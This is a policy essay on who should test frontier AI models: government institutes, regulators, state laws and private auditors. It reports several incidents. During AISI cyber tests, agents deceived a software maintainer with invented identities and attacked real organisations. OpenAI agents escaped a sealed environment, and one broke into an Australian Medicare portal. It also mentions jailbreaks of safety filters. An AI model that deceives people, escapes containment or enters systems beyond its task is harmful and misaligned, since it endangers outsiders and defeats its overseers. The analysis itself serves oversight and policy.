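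In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that the British and American institutes had found ways round prototypes of its safety filters. One method was so general that Anthropic redesigned the filters instead of just blocking it.

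These cases are the clearest evidence that government testers can find flaws a developer has missed, because the developers acknowledged this themselves. A company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, though it may like to be seen cooperating with governments. The Anthropic case also shows the value of early access, since the company could still change the design before customers depended on it.

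However, AISI's record of breaking every model shows the limits of repairs. If its testers still get through after years of reporting weaknesses, the fixes have at best made attacks slower and more expensive. This still helps, because many criminals would give up long before AISI does, but a well-funded attacker might not.

### AISI's accident

In July 2026 AISI lost control of one of its own tests. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, it ran a single cyber exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. It gave the agents internet access so they could find tools as a real attacker would, and switched off safeguards against cyber misuse.

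In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left messages and account details online, which agents in later runs found and used.

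Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) distinguishes these agents, which AISI had deliberately given internet access, from OpenAI's, which escaped from a sealed environment before the attack on Hugging Face. Having that access makes the agents' behaviour less impressive as hacking, but it hardly excuses AISI, which knew about it and could have monitored them.

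AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. But the runs had begun three days earlier, and AISI had not set up its monitoring to follow evaluations in real time. The instructions also didn't explicitly forbid the agents from deceiving people, and the nearly impossible task may have pushed them towards unusual methods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

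AISI had reasons to expect trouble in the July exercise. In March it had published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of restricted environments. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its own restricted environments had identified AISI by name and worked out who was operating it. People at AISI were studying the danger, but the design of the July exercise did not reflect what they knew.

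AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it, and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designed them. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most evaluation work. It described the changes as the first phase of its improvements.

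Anthropic recovered faster from its own testing incidents. It disclosed them on 30 July and had resumed external cyber tests by 31 August, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. As part of a broader security effort, it moved about 150 product engineers to security work, more people than AISI employs. One repair may have been harder than the other, but a large company can reassign staff on a scale that AISI can't.

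The accident produced useful evidence. AISI said it had never before seen an agent target real people in this way, and the agent deceived them without being told to. AISI later drew on earlier incidents to test GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour in a simulation, where it could not harm anyone. But the evidence doesn't justify having caused the accident, and the maintainer who received the harmful code had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

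By the time of Zero Energy, AISI was running its models offline and monitoring what they did. The configuration error in that test put nobody outside at risk, but it made the result harder to interpret. Developers make such mistakes too. In September, OpenAI corrected some published health results for GPT-6 Astra because it had set up the tests wrongly.

### Whether a small team only lends approval

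Critics can argue that a small government team does more harm than good. If it arrives late and tests only a few things, it may miss most of a model's problems, yet the developer can still tell customers that the government tested the model. AISI doesn't approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out, but customers may mistake a test for an approval.

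A simple calculation supports both this objection and the usual reply. Suppose a developer has missed ten serious flaws, and a government team has the same chance of finding each one, independent of the others.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Chance of finding at least one | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 9 |
| 20% | 89% | 8 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

Even a weak team will probably find something the developer missed. If a model has ten flaws, fixing one may prevent a serious accident, so the work can easily be worth its cost. But nine flaws remain, and the public would be wrong to treat the model as safe. More staff would reduce the number left, though even a team that found half of the original ten would leave five.

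AISI and its American counterpart have found flaws that developers then repaired. AISI also detected a change in GPT-6 Astra's behaviour that OpenAI's overall result didn't reveal. But AISI says that its methods draw on past incidents and that spotting entirely new kinds of failure remains an unsolved problem.

A government evaluator can reduce the risk of false reassurance by publishing what it tested and what it left out. AISI did this for Zero Energy, listing the missing security team, the unusual network and its own configuration error. CAISSI, by contrast, has largely stopped publishing results since announcing its 2026 agreements with developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear at the time of the announcement what standards the centre would use. A developer can therefore say that CAISSI tested its model, but customers cannot find out whether the centre tested for the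 danger that worries them.

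## Who must answer for a test result

A government evaluator with skilled staff and good access could still lack standing, the last of the things that premise 4 says it can get. Somebody needs a duty to act if the evaluator finds that a model is dangerous, and somebody needs the power to ask why if the evaluator does its tests badly.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. It has three conditions: outsiders can see what a body does, a competent forum can make it justify itself, and that forum can impose consequences. For AI evaluation, these become three questions:

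- To whom must the evaluator explain itself?
- What must it publish?
- What follows from a bad result?

Rost gives American regulation of AI medical devices a strong rating. The Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of reported harms, and can order a recall. The rating is one person's judgement, but no evaluator of frontier models has an arrangement this complete.

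| | To whom must it explain itself? | What must it publish? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its board and shareholders, and a court or regulator if one gets involved | In California, a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. New York will require much the same from 2027 | The developer decides, usually under its own framework |
| AISI | Ministers and, through them, Parliament | Its spending, through departmental accounts, but no test results | AISI can warn the developer and ministers |
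| CAISSI | The Commerce Department and, in practice, the White House. Congress can ask questions | No test results, and it has largely stopped publishing them | CAISSI can't block a model, though its parent department may find another power to use |
| AI Office | The European Commission, which answers to the European Parliament and the EU's courts | No general duty to publish test results | The Commission can demand changes, impose a fine, or restrict or recall the model |

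California requires developers to publish more than Britain, the United States or the EU requires of its own testers. The public testing bodies answer to more people than developers do, but only the EU's AI Office has legal powers over the models it tests.

### Boards, investors and courts

A developer's testers report to its executives, and the board oversees the executives on behalf of the shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest as well as profit. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the public has to rely on them to do it.

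When Anthropic went public in November, it took on a further duty to tell investors about important risks to the business. Those include a danger that could ruin the company, but may not include a danger to strangers that would cost the company little. This is the same gap that premise 1 describes.

Courts can order a developer to hand over documents and pay damages, but only if someone sues. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

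The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can demand answers without waiting for a victim to sue. On 30 September it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. They covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency intended to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

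The FTC can therefore extract more from a developer than AISI can. But the FTC investigates unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and many victims of an AI accident won't be the developer's customers. If a company falsely told its customers that it kept test agents isolated, the FTC could call that deceptive. It is less clear what the agency could do for a foreign government whose website those agents attacked.

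The News International reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they have instructed in cyber tests go on to hack somebody. Such liability would also protect outsiders, but his suggestion isn't law. A law against deception can also encourage companies to stay silent, because making fewer promises lowers their risk of breaking one.

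### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. In the report, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders took part in it.

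New York's law requires more than California's in some respects. Developers must describe their safety measures in detail, while California requires them to describe only their approach. A new developer-funded office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and, from 2028, publish its own annual reports.

Neither law sets a level of risk above which a developer must hold back a model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature removed the ban in negotiations. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

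A developer could therefore publish an alarming assessment, release the model and still comply, as long as its own framework allowed the release. This gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague. Publishing the assessment still helps, because customers, journalists and other governments can react to it even if the state can't.

### AISI and Parliament

The National Audit Office, which audits British government departments for Parliament, can examine how AISI's parent department spends its money. Committees of MPs can question ministers and officials, and AISI's director has had to explain the loss of Mythos 5.1 to one such committee.

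But MPs get little information to judge the testing by. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that, according to DSIT's accounts for 2025–26, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. That number shows that AISI was productive, but MPs can't learn from it how many of the vulnerabilities the developers repaired, or whether a better evaluator would have found hundreds.

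Cavanaugh and Camilleri say only legislation could end AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill. No statute requires AISI to tell Parliament when a developer refuses access. In September, journalists revealed the White House's request to withhold models, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. In a public statement carried by Business Standard, the government praised AISI's close work with the Americans and the companies but didn't say whether AISI had lost access to anything.

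Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report of the White House request and the Telegraph's report that access would return, so even this figure seems to come from news reports.

A duty on AISI to report each refusal to Parliament would need no new power over developers. AISI could list the models it had asked for and the answers it got without revealing how any model works. The list would give companies some reputational reason to agree. Ministers might dislike a list that would have embarrassed the American government in September, but MPs could learn from it, without relying on a leak, that British testing had stopped.

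### The AI Office's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can go through several steps:

1. It asks the developer for documents and other information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it evaluates the model itself.
3. It demands that the developer correct a problem or reduce a risk.
4. In an extreme case, the Commission restricts the model, withdraws it from the market or recalls it.

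The Commission can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. For a developer with turnover equivalent to $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, the same as the cost of six weeks of delay in the earlier example about testing time.

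A large maximum fine only deters a company that expects to pay it. If that developer thought it had a 10% chance of receiving the full fine, the expected cost would be $60 million, less than the cost of one week's delay. The power to take a model off the European market could matter more, because the company would lose sales for as long as the order lasted.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, who writes as a representative of companies that dealt with the office, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. It describes one set of requests about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release, and another set sent to more than 30 companies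 that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about safety and security. If Mondaq is right, most of those companies were answering questions about copyright and training data, and the number examined for safety could be much smaller. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received either set of questions.

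On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded to the escapes of OpenAI's agents by telling developers to "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that Regnier also mentioned the power to recall models, which the Commission had publicly raised for the first time in connection with specific incidents. But the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

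By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used these powers to fine a developer, restrict a model or force one to undergo a test. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the threat of enforcement may already be making developers behave better. The AI Office shows that a government can give an evaluator legal authority, but it has not yet shown that the evaluator will use that authority well.

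### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance programme Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model.

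The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

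The notification took much longer than the break-in:

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
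| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The Australian government tells the public |

OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the incident in a review of billions of agent runs, when Services Australia hadn't noticed anything. A government evaluator would have been very unlikely to discover it by testing a model, since the evidence was in the company's records. But OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before telling the portal's owner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

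The four evaluators' legal regimes would have done little to speed this up:

| Regime | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Who would have received the report? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not | The new state office, within 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | Doubtful | The AI Office |
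| AISI and CAISSI | No | Nobody |

Both state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Their definitions cover deaths and injuries after a loss of control, a catastrophe that has happened, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads file names on a statistics server without hurting anyone doesn't seem to qualify.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48, so it might cover an agent that a company uses only internally. But the Act defines serious incidents by outcomes such as serious harm to health or property and disruption of critical infrastructure, and this breach probably doesn't meet that definition.

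If the state laws had covered the breach and OpenAI had learned of it on 12 August, the company would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's law and by 27 August under California's, both before 10 September. But the report would have gone to state officials, who would then have had to think to contact the Australian government. The deadlines also start when the company discovers an incident, so they wouldn't have shortened the roughly eight weeks OpenAI took to find the breach.

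A duty to notify the owner of any system an agent enters without permission would have suited this case much better. It would not require a judgement about catastrophe, and the owner could fix the weakness before someone more dangerous found it.

After a request from Australian senator Fatima Payman, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and messages in November, which showed how slowly officials had passed the warning on. Information Age says the incident has also given the government more reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Parliament held the officials who received the warning to account, but nobody in Australia could make OpenAI publish its own messages from between 12 August and 10 September.

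### How the United States restricted Anthropic's models

The United States has no settled law on which test results justify restricting a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models anyway, using export rules.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version of Mythos with extra safeguards for the public. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restriction, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

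Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* gives two legal grounds for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

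Neither ground sets a standard for testing a model, and it is unclear whether either covers what Anthropic was doing. The weights stayed in the United States while foreigners sent the model questions over the internet. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers such a question.

The evidence was disputed too. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told the government. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity firm, said the information Fable gave was far more useful to defenders than attackers (Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*). Officials may have had better evidence, but they didn't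 publish it.

The restriction got results. Within 18 days Anthropic added a safeguard against the technique, according to a source quoted in The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. It also agreed to work with the government on the security of future models and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to bring the licences back if Anthropic broke its commitments. AISI has no comparable leverage over developers.

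But those terms came from a private negotiation and apply to one company. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts policy made through individual enforcement decisions with public rulemaking, in which affected people can comment before a rule takes effect. He accepts that governments often start with individual decisions when a technology is changing quickly. Even so, another developer can't tell from the Anthropic case which test result would lead to the same letter.

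An export rule is also badly matched to the danger. On its face, the June order allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable but barred Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who might have helped repair it. A law written for AI models could instead have required the company to fix the weakness by a set date, with a published test to show the repair worked.

### Whether enforcement makes developers less candid

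One reason to leave AISI without such powers is that developers may tell it more, including about weaknesses in their systems. If AISI could fine a company hundreds of millions, the company's lawyers would probably want to check every answer before its engineers gave it. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave AISI details of their safety filters and repaired flaws it found, which gives this argument some support.

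The value of candour depends on what the developer does next. Suppose a voluntary evaluator learns of 80% of serious flaws and a regulator learns of only 50%. The other figures here are also illustrative:

| Type of flaw and evaluator | Chance of finding it | Chance of repair once found | Overall chance of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to repair, voluntary evaluator | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Cheap to repair, regulator | 50% | 100% | 50% |
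| Expensive to repair, voluntary evaluator | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Expensive to repair, regulator | 50% | 90% | 45% |

The voluntary evaluator finds more flaws than the regulator, so it does better when the developer would be glad to repair them. When a repair means delaying or abandoning a product, the regulator does better because it can enforce the repair. With these figures for expensive flaws, a developer would have to repair at least 56% of them voluntarily for the voluntary evaluator to do better than the regulator.

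A developer's interest is most likely to conflict with the public's when a problem is expensive to fix. If the developer ignores a voluntary evaluator's finding, other people can sometimes protect themselves, as the British government hoped when it warned business leaders about Mythos. But software patches can't protect a company from a biological weapon, and most people will never hear of the finding.

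A regulator can also get information without the developer's cooperation. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. An employee who thinks management is hiding a bad result could tell the AI Office, which can demand the documents.

Even an evaluator with no powers of its own can't promise that enforcers won't obtain what it learns. The FTC planned to request information from METR as well as from developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays a CBS report. A developer that expects the FTC to obtain METR's notes may become as guarded with METR as it would be with a regulator.

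## How the work could be divided between public and private evaluators

Even if industry can't replace public testing altogether, private organisations might still do most of the testing, as long as developers don't choose or pay them. For example, a government could write the questions, hire a firm to run them on the model, and judge the answers itself. Government staff may also need to run some tests themselves, and older industries offer some guidance on which ones.

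### Nine industries compared

Stein and colleagues rated nine auditing regimes, eight of them American, on four factors that make an audit "critical":

- Possible harm to outsiders, which they judged from a national risk register.
- Uncertainty about the risk, which they judged from the length of the relevant technical standards and the share still under development.
- The cost of verifying a company's claims, which they judged from how invasive the checks were.
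- The sensitivity of the information, which they judged from official secrecy classifications.

They also rated how concentrated the market was, how rare the auditors' skills were, and how much attention the public paid to the risk. The table shows the average of all these ratings, on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| What the auditors check | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Cyber security at nuclear plants | 2.7 |
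| Aircraft | 2.4 |
| Medical software | 2.3 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 |
| Cyber security at defence contractors | 1.9 |
| Cyber security of power grids | 1.9 |
| Credit ratings | 1.5 |
| Listed companies' accounts | 1.4 |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.4 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.9 |

Public bodies generally do more of the auditing in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Checking an aircraft takes on-site inspections and tests in real conditions, and checking a nuclear plant's cyber defences means seeing restricted information. Officials leave radio devices to private testers because companies make so many kinds that a public body would struggle to test them all. A faulty device also does comparatively little harm, and a tester can check it without long trials or secret information.

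Advanced AI could fall almost anywhere in the table, from below power grids to above nuclear plants. The table can therefore support either heavy or lighter government involvement, depending on whether the reader expects AI catastrophes.

The comparison also can't show which arrangement works best, since Stein and colleagues did not measure effectiveness. They assumed that a regime works better when the auditor's strengths fit the industry's risks, and then looked at what governments do. Existing government practice may be flawed. For example, aircraft certification, which comes second in the table, approved the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes.

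The right division may change over time. In several industries, including aviation and medical devices, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information and wrote more standardized guidelines. Private auditors later took over some of the work. If AI follows the same path, government testing may be most useful now, while there is no agreed way to do it.

### Four AI tests

Stein and colleagues turn their findings into a rule with three steps:

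1. Ask how critical the audit is. A public body, or someone whom a public body appoints, should carry out a critical audit. Companies should select their own auditors only if the risks are well understood and the test follows a standard procedure.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. Private firms have the advantage when there are many audits and little sensitive information.
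3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths fit the first two answers.

Here is how the rule applies to four tests of a frontier developer:

| Test | How standard is it? | Sensitive information | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard benchmark | Very: software asks the questions and counts the answers | Little, unless the questions concern weapons | A private firm, under public oversight |
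| A check of the company's risk procedures | Fairly: other industries have similar audits | Mostly business secrets | A private auditor, under public oversight |
| A security audit | Fairly, though some inspection is manual | Weak points that a thief could use | A private auditor for routine checks, a public body or its appointee for the most sensitive ones |
| A white-box test for biological misuse | Hardly at all | Knowledge about weapons, and the model's internals | A public body or its appointees |

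Running a benchmark is routine, but officials would still have to judge what the score means. The first step of the rule is also stricter than it looks. Although a benchmark follows a standard procedure, the developer arguably shouldn't pick the tester, because the risks of frontier models are not yet well understood.

An auditor checking a company's risk procedures would read its policy, look at records of its release decisions and interview staff. Accountants and compliance specialists already do this kind of work. But if the policy is vague, as many developers' frameworks are, the company can pass the audit without having promised much, so someone outside the company also has to set a standard for the policy.

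Security firms can test whether an intruder could steal a model's weights, but they may not know what a foreign intelligence service can do. Some of this testing could therefore require people with security clearances.

For the biological test, Stein and colleagues suggest that the public body could form a joint team of officials who know about threats, appointed experts in biology, and senior staff from the developer who know the model. Under the rule, then, the government must choose the testers even for the most critical tests, but they don't all have to be government employees.

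### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving private bodies a much larger role, an idea the pair first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would probably be among the firms regulated.

Hadfield and Clark start from two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to turn a goal such as "AI models should be safe" into detailed requirements. If governments leave the details to industry, people whom voters can't remove end up making political choices. Engineers can reasonably settle the size of a screw thread among themselves, but technical committees now also write standards on whether an AI system discriminates, and most of the engineers on them work for the companies that will use the standards. The public has to pay to read these standards. Hadfield and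 Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 of them and had to agree not to share them.

Under their plan, the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators, but it can choose which and switch later. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might meet it by analysing data from the cars, and another by writing rules for their software. A regulator can lose its licence if its clients' accident rate exceeds the maximum.

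The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but not on how safe their clients have to be, because their licences would set that standard. A regulator that invented a cheaper way to find dangerous behaviour would win customers, so investors would have a reason to fund better testing tools. Private regulators could also pay salaries that governments can't, and sell the same service in several countries. Hadfield and Clark would have these firms take over some of the red-teaming that developers now do themselves.

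This is the best argument for private provision because it addresses both skill and conflicts of interest. A private regulator would still depend on developers for its income, but it could lose its licence, and therefore all its customers, if it were too lenient with developers.

### What the government would still have to know

The plan works only if the government can tell when a regulator has failed. Car accidents happen often enough to measure their rate, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the government allowed at most one catastrophe per 1,000 model releases. A regulator would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that it met this limit, which would take about 150 years at 20 releases a year.

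The government would therefore have to measure something that happens more often. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that lawmakers could set targets for incidents involving injury or property damage once enough data exist. The government could also count how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

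An official who doesn't understand the attack can misread a result like "95% of attempts blocked." If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. That risk might be acceptable for insults but not for instructions to make a nerve agent. Officials would also need to make sure developers hadn't trained their models on the test questions.

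Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need technical expertise to judge the private regulators they license. They suggest, for example, that a government could attack a drone's software to test the regulator that had approved it. For frontier models, officials would have to try to break models that a private regulator had approved. AISI's red team already does very similar work, so a regulatory market would still need something like AISI.

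*Both eyes open* (2023), which uses a formal model to study regulatory markets, assumes that the government can set the private regulators' incentives and require AI companies to work with at least one of them. Neither assumption currently holds for AI in Britain or at the federal level in the United States.

Credit ratings show what can go wrong when companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies had a government designation, but they still gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Hadfield and Clark could reply that the licences they propose would depend on results, whereas these agencies kept their designation despite their poor results. But the agencies'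 failure became obvious only when the housing market collapsed, and for some AI risks it would be too late if only a disaster revealed that the evaluators had failed.

A small market makes the threat of losing a licence less believable. If three private regulators served five developers and one lost its licence, the other two might not have enough staff to take on its clients. Officials might therefore keep a mediocre regulator open to avoid disruption. Hadfield and Clark say the market must be large enough to support several regulators, but the frontier AI market may not be.

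Private regulators would also have to recruit from the industry they oversee. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes requiring staff to sell conflicting investments, keeping people who recently worked for frontier developers off the board, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules, like waiting periods for government testers, would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

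### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues also want a largely private system, partly to avoid depending on governments being skilled and fast enough. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. Unlike Charnock's three access levels, the AALs cover the whole company, including its computers, staff and decision-making.

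| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, with black-box access and some internal documents | Differences between what the company writes and what it does | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with grey-box access, interviews and records of decisions | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
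| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might say that it found no sign in three weeks that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyber-attack, but it would be relying on the company's word for much else. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model it examined was the one on sale. Only AAL-4 is designed to catch a company determined to deceive its auditors.

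Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels infeasible but hoped that investment could make AAL-3 possible in 2027. The cost figures are very rough guesses. Several of the paper's many authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain work from such a system.

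Higher audit levels need more public involvement. A single private organisation could carry out an AAL-1 audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must fund the audit, and an oversight body must see the full report. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues think the government would probably have to take part, because auditors would need legal powers and national security information.

A test doesn't rank high on this scale just because a government runs it. When AISI has a few days or weeks with one model before release, its test probably gives no more than limited assurance about the developer as a whole. A private auditor who spends a year inside the company could learn more.

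### American laws and bills

American lawmakers have mostly chosen private evaluators with some public supervision. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the laws and proposals as they stood in October 2026:

| | Status | Who approves evaluators? | What is compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | No named authority, but auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies | A yearly audit of large frontier developers, from 2028 |
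| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | The state's Government Operations Agency | Designation by 2028 for organisations that want to be independent verification organisations. No company has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | The same agency keeps a register | Registration of AI auditors by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | The state's consumer protection department, which can choose up to five for a pilot | Nothing: AI companies take part voluntarily |
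| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | The federal Commerce Department | An assessment of very large frontier developers every six months |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Mainly CAISI, now CAISSI | Audits of frontier models every six months, if Congress adopts the draft |

The survey mentions no public fund in any of the six, and no public body to assign evaluators to companies. Developers would therefore presumably choose among the qualified evaluators and pay them, which keeps the conflict of interest described in premise 3. Illinois's requirement of financial independence could help if courts read it to exclude auditors that rely on a developer's fees, and not only those that own its shares.

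According to the survey's summaries, none of the six has government staff test the models. California would judge the evaluators, and Connecticut would set the standards for its pilot. The FRONTIER AI Act would have the federal centre develop evaluation methods as well. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can evaluate a model itself.

Illinois will require developers to get an audit but has no agency to approve the auditors. California will approve evaluators, but hiring one is optional. A developer could voluntarily use a California-approved evaluator for its Illinois audit, which might raise standards in both states.

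Whether Illinois has given private firms the right job depends on what the auditors do. Under the three-step rule, they could check whether a developer follows its procedures for catastrophic risk. They would be a poor choice to run a new test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, at least if the developer had picked them. Yearly audits are also infrequent for an industry in which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

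Connecticut is trying to encourage evaluation rather than require it, by letting a company that passes an evaluation use the result as supporting evidence if somebody sues it. This gives careful companies a reason to volunteer, but it also gives companies a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The draft Great American AI Act would protect the evaluators themselves from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. More firms might then become evaluators, but the victims of a careless evaluation couldn't sue the evaluator.

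### OpenAI's deadline

In June 2026 OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release, once the centre had enough skill and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Outside firms certified by CAISI would also assess developers periodically.

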